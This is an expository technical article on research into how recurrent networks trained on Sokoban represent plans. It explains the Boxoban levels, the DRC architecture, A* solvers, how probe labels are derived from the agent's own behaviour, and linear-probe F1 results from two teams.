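# Testing for plans inside Sokoban-playing recurrent networks with solvers, probes and interventions

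## Sokoban, the Boxoban levels and the recurrent agent

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled warehouse until every box is on a marked square. Hiroyuki Imabayashi wrote the first version in Japan in 1981. AI researchers have long used the game to study planning because its rules are simple, but a hard level can need several hundred pushes in the right order.

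In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network to play Sokoban purely by trial and error. They gave it neither the rules nor a search procedure, yet it behaved in several respects like a program that plans. Two teams have since looked for plans inside networks of the same design. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wrote *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which they revised in May 2025. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), mainly at the University of Cambridge, wrote *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The teams overlap, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author of both papers.

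Both teams found that they could decode upcoming box pushes from the network's internal activity, and that editing this activity could change what the agent did. They tested the decoded pushes against the moves the agent later made, which may not be the best moves or even good ones.

### The rules, and how one push can lose a level

A level is a grid of walls and floor seen from above. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes.

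Sokoban is difficult mostly because the player cannot pull boxes. In the small level below, `#` is a wall, `$` a box, `.` a target and `@` the player.

```
  before          after one push up

  ######          ######
  #    #          #  $ #
  #  $ #          #  @ #
  # .@ #          # .  #
  ######          ######
```

On the left, the level can be solved in six moves. The player goes right and up, pushes the box left, goes up and left to stand above it, and pushes it down onto the target. On the right, the player has pushed the box up instead, and the level can no longer be solved. The box is against the top wall, so the player cannot get above it to push it back down. It can only slide along the top row, which does not contain the target.

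A deadlock is a position from which the level can no longer be solved. Some deadlocks are as obvious as this one, but others only become apparent much later. For example, a box pushed early onto a convenient target may block a corridor that another box needs. In general, deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so nobody expects to find a fast method that works for every level.

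A deadlock greatly lowers the agent's total reward in these experiments, but most of the loss comes after the push that causes it. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses a small amount on every step. With FAR.AI's step penalty of 0.1, an agent that places all four boxes in 30 steps, the median solution length for the main training levels, ends with 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points. An agent that traps its first box can still collect 3 points for the others, but it misses the 10 and keeps losing 0.1 per step until the episode stops at step 120, so it ends at −9 or worse. The push that traps the box has the same 0.1 penalty as any other step, and may even earn a point if it puts the box on the wrong target. An agent that follows the immediate reward will therefore cause deadlocks that it could avoid by looking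 a few steps ahead.

### The Boxoban levels

The networks trained on Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels that DeepMind released for this purpose. Every level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, *boxoban levels*, 2018). The outermost squares are always wall, so the playable area is 8×8.

The collection has three parts. The "unfiltered" part contains the generator's output with duplicates removed: 900,000 levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The "medium" part has 450,000 training and 50,000 validation levels, and the "hard" part has 3,332 levels in all.

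DeepMind made the medium and hard parts by removing levels that its own networks could solve. For the medium part, the team trained a small network of the kind described below, wiping its memory before every move, and it solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. The team then generated new levels and kept only those that the network failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard part, the team trained a larger network, with its memory intact, on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%. They then ran it on a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

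A "hard" Boxoban level is thus one that is hard for a network of this family at a certain stage of its training. Its solution need not be long, and a person need not find it difficult. The unfiltered part also contains occasional hard levels, because nobody removed them. The filtering is useful for studying planning. A network that loses its memory at every move has to judge each position afresh, so the medium levels probably contain many positions where this is not enough.

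### The network, step by step

The design is called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. DRC(*D*,*N*) has *D* layers of memory and runs through them *N* times before each move. Nearly all the work on plans concerns DRC(3,3).

For each move, the encoder, a pair of convolutional layers, first turns the observation at time *t* into a grid $i_t$ with 32 numbers, or channels, for every square. A convolution computes a square's new values from those on that square and its near neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

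Next come the memory layers. An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a standard recurrent unit that keeps a store of numbers called the cell state and updates it through gates, which are multipliers that the network computes afresh each time. With $k$, $w$ and $r$ for the gates that control keeping, writing and reading (the literature calls them forget, input and output gates), one update is

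$$c_{\text{new}} = k \odot c_{\text{old}} + w \odot \text{candidate}, \qquad h = r \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies number by number, $c$ is the cell state and $h$ is the output. In a ConvLSTM the gates and the candidate values come from convolutions, here over 3×3 patches. The inputs are the encoded board, the output of the layer below, and the layer's own previous output.

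A ConvLSTM keeps the board's layout, whereas an ordinary LSTM would flatten the board into one long list. Each layer holds 32 cell-state numbers and 32 output numbers for every square, at that square's position. Both teams rely on this layout, which makes a square's position in the memory the natural place to look for anything the network stores about that square.

One pass through all the layers is a tick. If $s_t$ stands for the cell states and outputs of all layers at the end of step *t*, and $f_\theta$ for one tick, then the computation for a single move is

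$$s_{t,0} = s_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t,n} = f_\theta(i_t,\, s_{t,n-1}) \ \text{ for } n = 1,\dots,N, \qquad s_t = s_{t,N}.$$

Each layer has its own weights, but every tick reuses them, so extra ticks add computation without adding parameters. DRC(3,3) performs nine layers of computation in sequence for each move. Under the first equation, the network starts each move from the state in which it ended the last one, so a half-finished calculation can carry over. In a "thinking step", the experimenters show the agent the same board again and discard its chosen action, so the network gets three more ticks on an unchanged position. DRC agents solve more levels when they get a few such steps at the start.

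Some further connections help information to move around:

- The encoded board feeds into every memory layer directly.
- A top-down connection carries the output of the last layer into the first layer at the next tick.
- A mechanism called pool-and-inject takes the mean and the maximum of each channel over the whole board, mixes these figures through a learned linear map and copies the result to every square at the next tick. Convolutions with 3×3 patches move information only one square per layer, so without this shortcut news from one side of the board could take most of a move to reach the other.

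Guez and colleagues removed each of these in turn and found that none was essential. Removing pool-and-inject slowed the network's early learning but did not change its final performance. Removing the top-down connection made final performance slightly lower and more variable between runs.

After the last tick, the network flattens the final layer's output and passes it through one more hidden layer, which feeds two heads. The policy head gives a score for each available action, and the agent uses these scores to sample or pick its move. The value head estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses IMPALA, an actor-critic method that makes an action more likely when the rewards that followed exceeded the value head's estimate, and less likely when they fell short. Both later teams discount future rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, so a finishing bonus of 10 that is 30 steps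 away counts for about 4, still far more than the penalty for walking there.

### Why planning in this network was a surprise

Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, comes in two broad types. A model-based agent has a component that predicts what the world will look like after a given action, so it can try out moves in this model before it makes one. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and Atari games, learns such a model and runs a tree search over it. A model-free agent has no such component. Its network is trained to map observations to actions and is never trained to predict the next board.

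The term describes how engineers build and train the agent, not what the network learns. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found that a DRC trained without a transition model (a rule for how positions change with each move) had learned parts of one.

In 2019, most definitions of planning required explicit deliberation with a model, so a planning agent without one was almost a contradiction. Researchers who wanted a network to learn planning from rewards usually built the structure of a planning algorithm into it. Some networks branched like search trees, while others simulated possible futures or repeated the steps of dynamic programming. Guez and colleagues instead used only generic components, convolutions and LSTMs, and relied on the network's capacity and repeated computation.

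They also set aside the definitions that depend on mechanism, because they questioned whether a definition should rule out planning in a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They proposed to judge by behaviour instead. A planner should cope with new situations in a domain with too many layouts to memorise, learn from relatively few examples, and do better when it has more time to compute.

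DRC(3,3) did well on all of these. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. Under the same conditions, I2A, which simulates futures with a learned model, solved 84%, although the paper that introduced I2A had reported 90% in a somewhat different set-up. Two designs with built-in planning algorithms, ATreeC and the Value Iteration Network, solved 57% and 56%. When trained on just 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did only 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had practised. Extra thinking steps raised its success on medium levels by about 5%.

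The DRC's skill at Sokoban is no longer remarkable. In 2020 a search program solved all ninety levels of the standard human-designed test suite, many of which are far larger than anything in Boxoban. The DRC remains interesting because it is small enough to analyse in detail. Bush and colleagues point out that its behaviour alone could not show whether it was planning, because a large stock of learned rules of thumb might produce the same signs of foresight in the environments that the DeepMind team tried. Distinguishing planning from such rules required examining the network's internal mechanism.

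### The two agents

Both teams trained their own DRC(3,3) on the 900,000 unfiltered training levels, following the DeepMind recipe closely. But their agents differ in ways that affect comparisons of their results.

| | Taufeeque and colleagues | Bush and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 10×10 colour image, one pixel per square | 8×8×7 grid of symbols |
| Actions | four moves | four moves, or stay put |
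| Charge per step | 0.1 | 0.01 (as printed) |
| Training steps | about 2 billion | 250 million |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 99.3% | 97.3% |

The Cambridge and FAR.AI observations carry the same information. The Cambridge version uses seven numbers per square to show which of seven things is there, such as a wall, a box or a box on a target, and leaves out the outer ring of walls. The FAR.AI network receives colours and has to learn what they mean, which is a small task compared with solving the puzzle.

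The difference in training is larger than the last row of the table suggests. FAR.AI's agent solved 95.4% of the unfiltered test levels after 100 million steps and 97.9% after 500 million, so the Cambridge agent's 97.3% after 250 million is about what one would expect. There was little left to gain on unfiltered levels after that. On the medium validation levels, FAR.AI's agent went from 47.9% at 100 million steps to 66.6% at 500 million and 76.6% at the end of training. Long training mostly improved performance on levels that need foresight, and findings from the two agents could differ for this reason alone.

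Bush and colleagues give the penalty per step as 0.01, as does the 2019 paper, while Taufeeque and colleagues use 0.1. If the printed figures are right, the FAR.AI agent loses a whole point by wasting ten steps, as much as it earns for placing a box, while the Cambridge agent loses a tenth of a point. Any habit of lingering in the FAR.AI agent is therefore harder to attribute to indifference to wasted steps.

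FAR.AI's network has 1.29 million parameters, while the DeepMind paper lists about 2.04 million for DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues asked the DeepMind paper's authors about this, and they confirmed that the two networks are of comparable size and that some of the printed counts were typographical errors. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) used the Cambridge findings to test automated research. AI agents that had the trained network but not the Cambridge paper recovered 75.8% of the findings on average.

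### Probes and interventions

Training does not fix what any one of a network's activations stands for. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations recorded from the finished network to predict some fact. A linear probe has one weight vector $w_k$ for each possible answer *k*. It computes a score $l_k = w_k^{\top} g$ from the activations *g* and picks the answer with the highest score. In Sokoban, *g* can be the 32 cell-state numbers for a single square, and the probe can predict the direction in which a box will next leave that square, with five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. Such a probe has 160 parameters, too few to solve a puzzle by itself. If it predicts well, the network has probably already computed most of the answer. To check this, Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board and compared the two.

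Even a good probe does not prove that the network uses the information the probe reads, which might be a by-product with no effect on the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also require an intervention, following earlier work on a network trained on the board game Othello. The experimenter edits the activations while the agent plays, for instance by adding the probe's weight vector for "left" at the square where a box stands, and checks whether the agent then pushes that box left. If it does so reliably, and the edit has not simply disrupted the network, the stored direction helps produce the behaviour.

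### What counts as a plan, and what counts as search

The two teams define planning slightly differently. Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. An agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is the usual definition from model-based learning, except that the agent does not need an explicit model to predict consequences. They accept signs that the agent avoids or improves bad plans as evidence of evaluation. Their definition covers only planning at decision time, so it excludes using a model during training to improve an agent's habits.

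Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and say that a network "causally represents" its plan if a simple model *m*, such as a linear probe, meets two conditions. In these conditions, $z_t$ is the network's current state, $s_k$ is a possible later state of the game, and $a_k$ is the agent's action in that state.

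- Prediction: $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$, on average, for later times *k*.
- Causality: when an experimenter changes $z_t$ so that *m* gives a different plan, the agent's actions change to match.

Because *m* receives the later state $s_k$ as well as the network's present state, the plan can be a set of standing instructions for particular squares, such as "when a box is on this square, push it right", rather than a numbered list of moves. These instructions work like arrows drawn on a map, and they suit a network whose memory has the shape of the board.

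Search also requires generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and choosing the plan with the highest value. The evaluation may be rough.

The definitions differ on an agent that holds a single route in memory and redraws it whenever it runs into a wall. Under FAR.AI's definitions, this agent has a plan if the route predicts and drives its moves, but it does not search. Under the Cambridge definition, it may well be planning, since redrawing a bad route is a sign of evaluation. Pictures of a network revising its route can therefore support the claim that it plans in Bush and colleagues' sense. To show that it searches in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, one would also have to find the rival routes and something in the network that compares where they lead.

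## What the decoded plans are checked against

A probe's score measures how well its predictions agree with a set of labels, so its meaning depends on where the labels come from. For a probe that reads plans, the labels could come from a solver that works out the best way to finish the level, or from a record of what the agent does as it plays on. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a solver on Boxoban, but both they and Bush and colleagues took their probes' labels from the agent's later moves.

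The two kinds of label can disagree even when the agent plays perfectly. In the level below, the box is at (0,0), the target at (1,1) and the agent at (−1,−1). The first coordinate increases to the right and the second upwards. All the squares are open floor, marked `-`.

```
  -  -  .
  -  $  -
  @  -  -
```

The agent can push the box right and then up, with the moves up, right, down, right, up. It can also push the box up and then right, with the moves right, up, left, up, right. Both solutions take five moves, the fewest possible: one to get behind the box, one to push it, two to walk round to another side and one to push it again.

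### How A* finds a shortest solution

A* is a general method for finding a shortest path, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968. In Sokoban, a state is the position of the agent and of every box, and a single move can lead to at most four other states. Four boxes and an agent can be arranged on an empty 8×8 floor in about 38 million ways, and walls reduce that number. An exact search of a Boxoban level is therefore feasible, though not always quick.

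For each state *s* that it reaches, A* stores the number of moves so far, $g(s)$, and an estimate of the number still needed, $h(s)$. The estimate is called the heuristic. The search then runs as follows:

1. Put the starting state on a list, with $g = 0$.
2. Take the state with the smallest $f = g + h$ off the list. If every box is on a target, stop and return the moves that led there.
3. Otherwise "expand" the state. Generate its successors, give each a *g* one higher, and add them to the list unless the search has already reached them in as few moves.
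4. Go back to step 2.

For the heuristic, Taufeeque and colleagues took the Manhattan distance (horizontal plus vertical) from each box to its nearest target and added these up:

$$h(s) = \sum_{\text{boxes } b}\ \min_{\text{targets } \tau}\ \big(|x_b - x_\tau| + |y_b - y_\tau|\big).$$

This sum never exceeds the true number of moves remaining. One move pushes at most one box by one square, so it lowers *h* by at most 1, and a solved level has $h = 0$. A state with $h = 7$ therefore needs at least seven more moves, and usually many more.

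A* finds a shortest solution if its heuristic *h* never overestimates the number of moves remaining. Suppose the shortest solution takes *C* moves. Until the search stops, its list contains a state on a shortest solution, reached in the fewest possible moves. That state has $f \le C$ because *h* does not overestimate what remains. A solved state at the end of a longer route has $h = 0$, so its *f* is the length of that route, which is more than *C*. A* always takes the smallest *f* first, so it cannot stop at the longer route. If *h* could overestimate, states on a shortest route might have *f* greater than *C*, and the search might return a longer route.

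In the example, the heuristic starts at 2, although the level needs five moves. Along the route that goes right first, *f* takes the values 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. It never exceeds 5, as the argument requires.

The estimate is low because it ignores walls and the agent's walking, and lets several boxes count the same target as their own. It also does not detect deadlocks. In the small level in the previous section, the push that trapped the box against the top wall raised *h* only from 2 to 3. A solver using only this heuristic would keep examining positions in which the box slides along the wall. Specialised solvers therefore add rules for discarding hopeless positions. Peters (2023), in *Solving Sokoban efficiently*, a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Berlin, describes several of these pruning techniques. FAR.AI's solver took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level on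 one processor.

### The published solutions

FAR.AI released its solver's output as a dataset called *boxoban-astar-solutions*. Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as optimal solutions to each puzzle, but they don't specify the file format or how many levels from each part of Boxoban it covers. Their median of 30 steps is for the unfiltered training levels, so the solver must have run on at least a good sample of those.

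The lengths are probably in moves rather than pushes, because the paper compares stretches of the agent's play with the median of 30, and the agent's steps include walking. The solution with the fewest moves may contain more pushes than necessary if an extra push saves a long walk. The heuristic is valid for either count, since a level with $h = 7$ needs at least seven pushes and therefore at least seven moves. Moves are the more relevant count for this agent because it receives the same penalty for walking as for pushing.

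Four things in the paper draw on optimal solutions or on the solver's work:

- The average length of the optimal solution measures the difficulty of levels that the agent solves only after a given number of thinking steps.
- The number of states that A* expands, or "expanded nodes", gives a second measure of difficulty, which turned out to be only weakly related to the thinking steps the agent needed.
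- The median length puts the agent's trajectories in proportion.
- In three case studies, letters on the boxes show the order in which the optimal solution places them.

None of these supplies a label for a probe.

### From moves to labels

An experimenter can turn any sequence of moves into labels, whether an agent, a solver or a person produced it. Take the box-direction label first. If $u_k$ is the direction of move *k*, the label of square *q* at step *t* is

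$$B_t(q) = \begin{cases} u_k & \text{if } k \ge t \text{ is the next step at which a box leaves } q,\\ \text{never} & \text{if no box leaves } q \text{ again.} \end{cases}$$

The simplest way to compute these labels is to work backwards through the episode. The experimenter starts with "never" on every square. For each move that pushes a box off a square, the direction of the push replaces that square's label. After processing move *t*, the experimenter has the labels for step *t*.

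For the example, the two solutions give these labels at the start, with `>` for right and `^` for up:

```
  right, then up        up, then right

     -  -  .               -  >  .
     -  >  ^               -  ^  -
     -  -  -               -  -  -
```

Every other square has the label "never", including the target, because the box stays there once it arrives.

The labels record routes but not timing. On a level with four boxes, they do not show which box will move first. If two boxes will cross the same square, the label describes only the earlier crossing until that crossing has happened. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that a complete plan would also need the order of the boxes and the agent's path between them. They concentrate on box directions because these matter most in a Sokoban plan, and they train separate probes for the next box the agent will move and the next target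 it will fill.

### Entering a square or leaving it

The agent-direction label follows the same principle, but the two teams define it differently. Bush and colleagues label a square with the direction the agent will move when it next steps onto it. Taufeeque and colleagues use the direction the agent takes from the square on its next visit, although they present their direction labels as essentially the same as Bush and colleagues'. FAR.AI's later paper on path channels also describes movement "from that square", so the difference is unlikely to be a wording error.

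The difference is easy to see on the route that pushes the box right first:

| Square | Box leaves | Agent enters (Bush and colleagues) | Agent leaves (Taufeeque and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1,−1) | never | never | up |
| (−1,0) | never | up | right |
| (0,0) | right | right | down |
| (0,−1) | never | down | right |
| (1,−1) | never | right | up |
| (1,0) | up | up | never |

The two agent labels disagree on all six squares because this route turns at every step. They would be identical on a straight stretch. On a longer route that crosses no square twice, they differ only at the corners and the two ends.

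One sentence in the Cambridge paper assigns the label "left" to a square that the agent enters "from the left", although an agent coming from the left is moving right. But the same passage states that the labels correspond to the agent's movement directions, and the intervention procedure also uses the direction in which the agent steps onto a square. The table therefore uses movement direction.

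Pairing the agent's entry with the box's exit makes sense because the agent in Sokoban pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square, so both move in the same direction. This happens at (0,0) and (1,0) in the table. The agent's leaving label at (0,0) is "down" because the agent has to back away from the box and walk round it. Bush and colleagues tried both the entry and exit versions of each label. With probes given only one square's activations, the agent's entry was moderately easier to decode than its exit, and the box's exit was slightly easier to decode than its entry.

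The two teams' results for agent directions therefore can't be compared directly, but their box-direction labels match because both teams record which way a box will leave a square.

### Labels from the agent's own play

Bush and colleagues ran the trained agent for 3,000 episodes to get training data and another 1,000 to get test data. They labelled each position by what happened later in the episode, so the labels could be assigned only after the episode ended. They formally define a label as a function of the current board, the square, the boards seen earlier in the episode, and the agent's parameters $\theta$. A label derived from a solver would need only the current board and the square, plus a rule for choosing between equally short solutions.

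The labels depend on $\theta$, so they change as the agent learns. When the Cambridge team studied 50 snapshots of the agent from the first part of training, it had to record new episodes and train new probes for each snapshot. Solver labels for a given board would have been the same at every snapshot.

Taufeeque and colleagues used the same kind of label, derived from the agent's behaviour. If the agent visits a square several times, the first future visit counts. The file names in FAR.AI's *learned-planner*, the public repository that holds the trained network and probes, are consistent with this, as the two direction probes are called "agents_future_direction_map" and "boxes_future_direction_map". In their later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues read individual channels directly instead of using probes, but they still checked how well those channels predicted the actual future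 movements of the agent and the boxes.

In these papers, a correct prediction is one that matches what the agent went on to do, though some of their vocabulary can obscure this. Bush and colleagues treat the probes' score as a measure of the "quality" of the agent's plan, and in their appendices they call it "correctness". Taufeeque and colleagues also write of plan quality, and they colour arrows green for correct predictions and red for incorrect ones. The paper describes the red arrows in one of FAR.AI's pictures as other plausible plans for the fourth box.

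### The agent's own plan and a good plan

If the agent in the example has settled on pushing right first and A* happens to return the solution that pushes up first, a probe that reads the agent's plan perfectly will disagree with the solver on all three squares from which either route pushes the box. The probe gives "right" at (0,0), "up" at (1,0) and "never" at (0,1), while the solver gives "up", "never" and "right". On an otherwise empty 8×8 floor, the probe agrees with the solver on the other 61 squares, all of them "never", whereas a worthless probe that predicted "never" everywhere would agree on 62.

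A fairer test would accept any shortest solution. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes such a test for single moves in DoorKey, a grid game with a key and a locked door. The researchers wanted to find out whether the best move is easier to decode from the agent's activations than the move the agent actually makes. As a control, they fitted their model to a planner's optimal moves instead of the agent's own, and left the recorded activations unchanged. The evaluation can then count any move that begins a shortest path as correct.

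Agreement with later behaviour is evidence that a decoded plan is the agent's own, whereas agreement with a solver is evidence that the plan is good. An agent's own plan can easily be bad. In one medium training level, Taufeeque and colleagues found their agent trying to put two boxes on the same target, endlessly pushing one box on and then moving it off to make room for the other. A probe that predicted all these moves would get a perfect score under behaviour-derived labels. That score would be deserved if the aim was to learn what the agent intends, but it would not be evidence that the plan was good.

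Labels derived from behaviour can also lower the score of an accurate probe. If the agent plans one route at step 3 and switches to another at step 6, the labels for step 3 come from the second route, so a probe that correctly decoded the first is marked wrong wherever the two differ. For the same reason, a score that rises over time shows that the decoded plan is getting closer to what the agent will eventually do. The plan may be improving, or the agent may just be settling on a route. The score would also rise if the agent dropped a good route for a bad one.

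How much this matters depends on how often the agent succeeds. When it solves a level, a plan that matches its later moves also works, even if it is not the shortest. Most of the Cambridge test data, which contain 25,700 positions from 1,000 unfiltered levels, come from solved levels. If the agent fails on about 3% of the levels and each failure runs to the time limit of nearly 120 steps, failed episodes account for roughly an eighth of the positions. FAR.AI tested its probes on medium levels, where its agent fails almost a quarter of the time. If a solved medium level takes about 40 steps, nearly half of the positions on those levels come from failed episodes. High agreement there shows that the probes predict the agent's moves well, but it is weaker evidence that the plans are sound.

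Comparing the decoded plans with solver solutions would show how good the plans are, but a literature search found no study that does this for a Sokoban network. Work on other tasks also often uses the model's own behaviour as the reference. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) studies networks that build delivery routes one stop at a time. It trains a probe to predict which stop the same network will choose a given number of steps later, and states that the probe "does not predict the optimal solution". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does use optimal play, but to judge the agent's actions. It compares them with the best policy on the real grid and the best policy on the agent's "cognitive map", so a move can be sensible given the map and still wrong on the grid.

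FAR.AI's published solutions would be a natural starting point for Sokoban, but they would not be enough. Each one starts from the opening position, so it no longer applies once the agent leaves the solver's route. The experimenter would then have to run A* again from the agent's current position, possibly many times per episode. After a deadlock, no solution exists, so the solver can't provide a label, although the agent may still have a plan for the boxes it can move.

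Training also doesn't always favour the shortest solution, because the discount of 0.97 per step rewards placing boxes early. With FAR.AI's rewards, finishing a 30-step level one step later lowers the agent's discounted return by about 0.17 points, while placing the first box at step 5 instead of step 20 raises it by about 0.31. A plan that the solver's labels mark as wrong could therefore earn a higher discounted return than the solver's own plan.

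## Reading future pushes and moves from the network's state

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the cell state of each memory layer separately to test whether the agent's later moves are already present in its memory. Their basic 1×1 probe has 160 parameters and predicts a square's label from that square's cell state after the last of the step's three ticks. It uses the same weights for every square. A 3×3 probe also receives the cell state of the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 parameters. The comparison probes have the same shapes but receive only the raw board's seven numbers per square.

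The 3,000 training episodes yielded 106,600 positions with 64 labelled squares each. The team therefore trained the probes on about 6.8 million examples, far too many for 160 parameters to memorise. The test episodes used different levels, taken from the validation set. The team trained every probe five times from different random starting weights, and the F1 scores of the 1×1 probes barely changed (standard deviations below 0.001). All five runs used the same trained agent, though, so this does not show how much the scores would vary between agents.

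### Why accuracy would mislead

Most squares have the label "never". Bush and colleagues do not report the exact share, but it can be roughly estimated from the precision and recall in their tables. If the four directions are equally common, "never" is correct for about 90% of squares for box directions and about 80% for agent directions. Even a probe that always predicts "never" would therefore be about 90% accurate on box directions.

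For this reason, the team reports macro F1. For one label, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the squares with that label that the probe finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels. The useless probe has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 for "never", which gives an F1 of 0.95, but it scores zero on the four directions. Its macro F1 is 0.19.

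For box directions at layer 2, the scores for never, up, down, left and right give

$$\tfrac{1}{5}(0.994 + 0.913 + 0.926 + 0.925 + 0.916) = 0.93,$$

while the 1×1 probe on the raw board gets

$$\tfrac{1}{5}(0.963 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.308) = 0.25.$$

The same two probes would score about 99% and 91% on accuracy, which looks like a modest difference. The same averages for the other probes are below.

| Probe input | Box directions, 1×1 | Box directions, 3×3 | Agent directions, 1×1 | Agent directions, 3×3 |
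|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Layer 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Layer 3 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Raw board | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes reinforcement-learning agents for the state of a hidden automaton, corrects for a dominant label in another way. It reports "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over always predicting the commonest label:

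$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}.$$

Based on the estimates above, the layer 2 probe closes about 87% of the gap between always predicting "never" and a perfect score on box directions, while the 1×1 probe on the raw board closes about 7%.

The raw-board probe does so badly because it sees only what is on the square itself. It never predicts up, down or left, and its precision for "right" is 27.07% for both box and agent directions. The two figures match probably because the probe has learned to predict "right" wherever there is a box that is not on a target, and "never" everywhere else. The agent can enter such a square only by pushing the box off it, so the two labels always agree there. This probe is easy to beat, and its poor performance shows only that knowing a square holds a box is not enough to tell which way the box will go.

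### Where the information sits

A larger patch improves the raw-board probe far more than the cell-state probes. For box directions, going from 1×1 to 3×3 raises the raw-board score from 0.25 to 0.52, but the layer 2 score only from 0.93 to 0.95. The pattern continues with 5×5 and 7×7 patches. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores a square's direction at that square's own position in the memory rather than spreading it over neighbouring positions.

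This is clearest for box directions at layer 2. At layers 1 and 3, the larger patch raises the score from 0.87 to 0.94, closing about half the gap to a perfect score. Some of the information in those layers may therefore be stored one square away from the square a 1×1 probe reads. But the gain could also come from the shape of routes. A box pushed right off one square arrives on the next and often continues right. A 3×3 probe can therefore use a neighbouring square's direction to help predict the centre square's, even if the network stores every direction at the correct square.

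Box directions are easier to decode than agent directions in every layer. Bush and colleagues inspected decoded plans from 18 positions, selected because the plan was complete and correct in at least one layer. Mistakes in the other layers were mostly in the agent's path, especially where it walks without pushing. The team suspects that the network works out the box routes first and then the agent's walking. The decoding scores fit this idea, but the agent's path is also harder to summarise with one arrow per square because it often crosses itself.

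### Other labels, and a timed list that was not there

The Cambridge team tested whether the network stores the directions of future pushes and moves or only the squares where they happen. They replaced the four directions with a single label, "again", so that the probe had only to predict whether a box would leave the square or the agent would step onto it. The scores rose only mildly. If the network had stored only the squares, removing the directions should have made the task much easier.

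A more natural way to write down a plan is as a list of moves, such as left, left, then up. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent plans this way by training probes to predict its action 1 to 10 steps ahead. Each probe received a layer's whole cell state and had 10,240 parameters, 64 times as many as a 1×1 probe. These probes did only slightly better than probes given the whole raw board. The team takes this as falsifying the hypothesis that the agent plans by forming a sequence of timed actions.

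A linear probe could not easily recover the list of moves from a map of directions, even a perfect one. Finding the fourth move means starting at the agent's square, following its arrow to the next square, and repeating. Which squares matter depends on where the earlier arrows led, but a linear probe gives each square a fixed weight. The map also doesn't record the order of the routes. We would therefore expect a poor score if the network stores its plan by place. Such a score rules out a list of moves by time step that a linear probe could read, but not one encoded nonlinearly.

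The next action is an exception, at least in FAR.AI's network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to read it from the last layer at any single square, with F1 scores of 85.0% for left, 91.9% for down and 92.2% for right. The network has to produce this action within the same step, so finding it there does not suggest that the network stores a longer list of actions.

Much of the work in such experiments is choosing the target, meaning what the probe should predict. When Du and Chung gave AI agents the Cambridge team's question and a trained network, their system recovered the probing findings better than the findings about how plans form or cause behaviour. The other automated systems they tried recovered at most 19.2% of all findings. Judging from those systems' research records, unsuitable probe targets chosen early seem to have held back the later analyses. A language model produces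 one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the obvious target is the token at a given future position. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict the token that a model will produce a given number of places ahead, and compares them with a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

### Probes on the hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes a larger input of 192 numbers per square, made up of 32 cell-state numbers and 32 output numbers from each of the three layers. They trained and tested the probes on the hard Boxoban levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed the less useful ones towards zero.

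The probe for box directions reached an F1 of 86.4%, and the one for agent directions reached 72.3%. The probe for the next box scored 74.2%, and the one for the next target scored 54.3%. Picking one of four boxes at random would give about 25%, so the network contains information about the order of the boxes, though linear probes recover it less reliably than the boxes' routes.

The two teams' numbers are not on the same scale:

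| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | unfiltered | hard |
| Steps | all | first five left out |
| Inputs per square (smallest probe) | 32, from one layer | 192, from three layers |
| Score | average of five F1 scores | one F1 from pooled counts |
| Agent label | direction of entry | direction of exit |
| Box directions | 0.93 | 86.4% |
| Agent directions | 0.86 | 72.3% |

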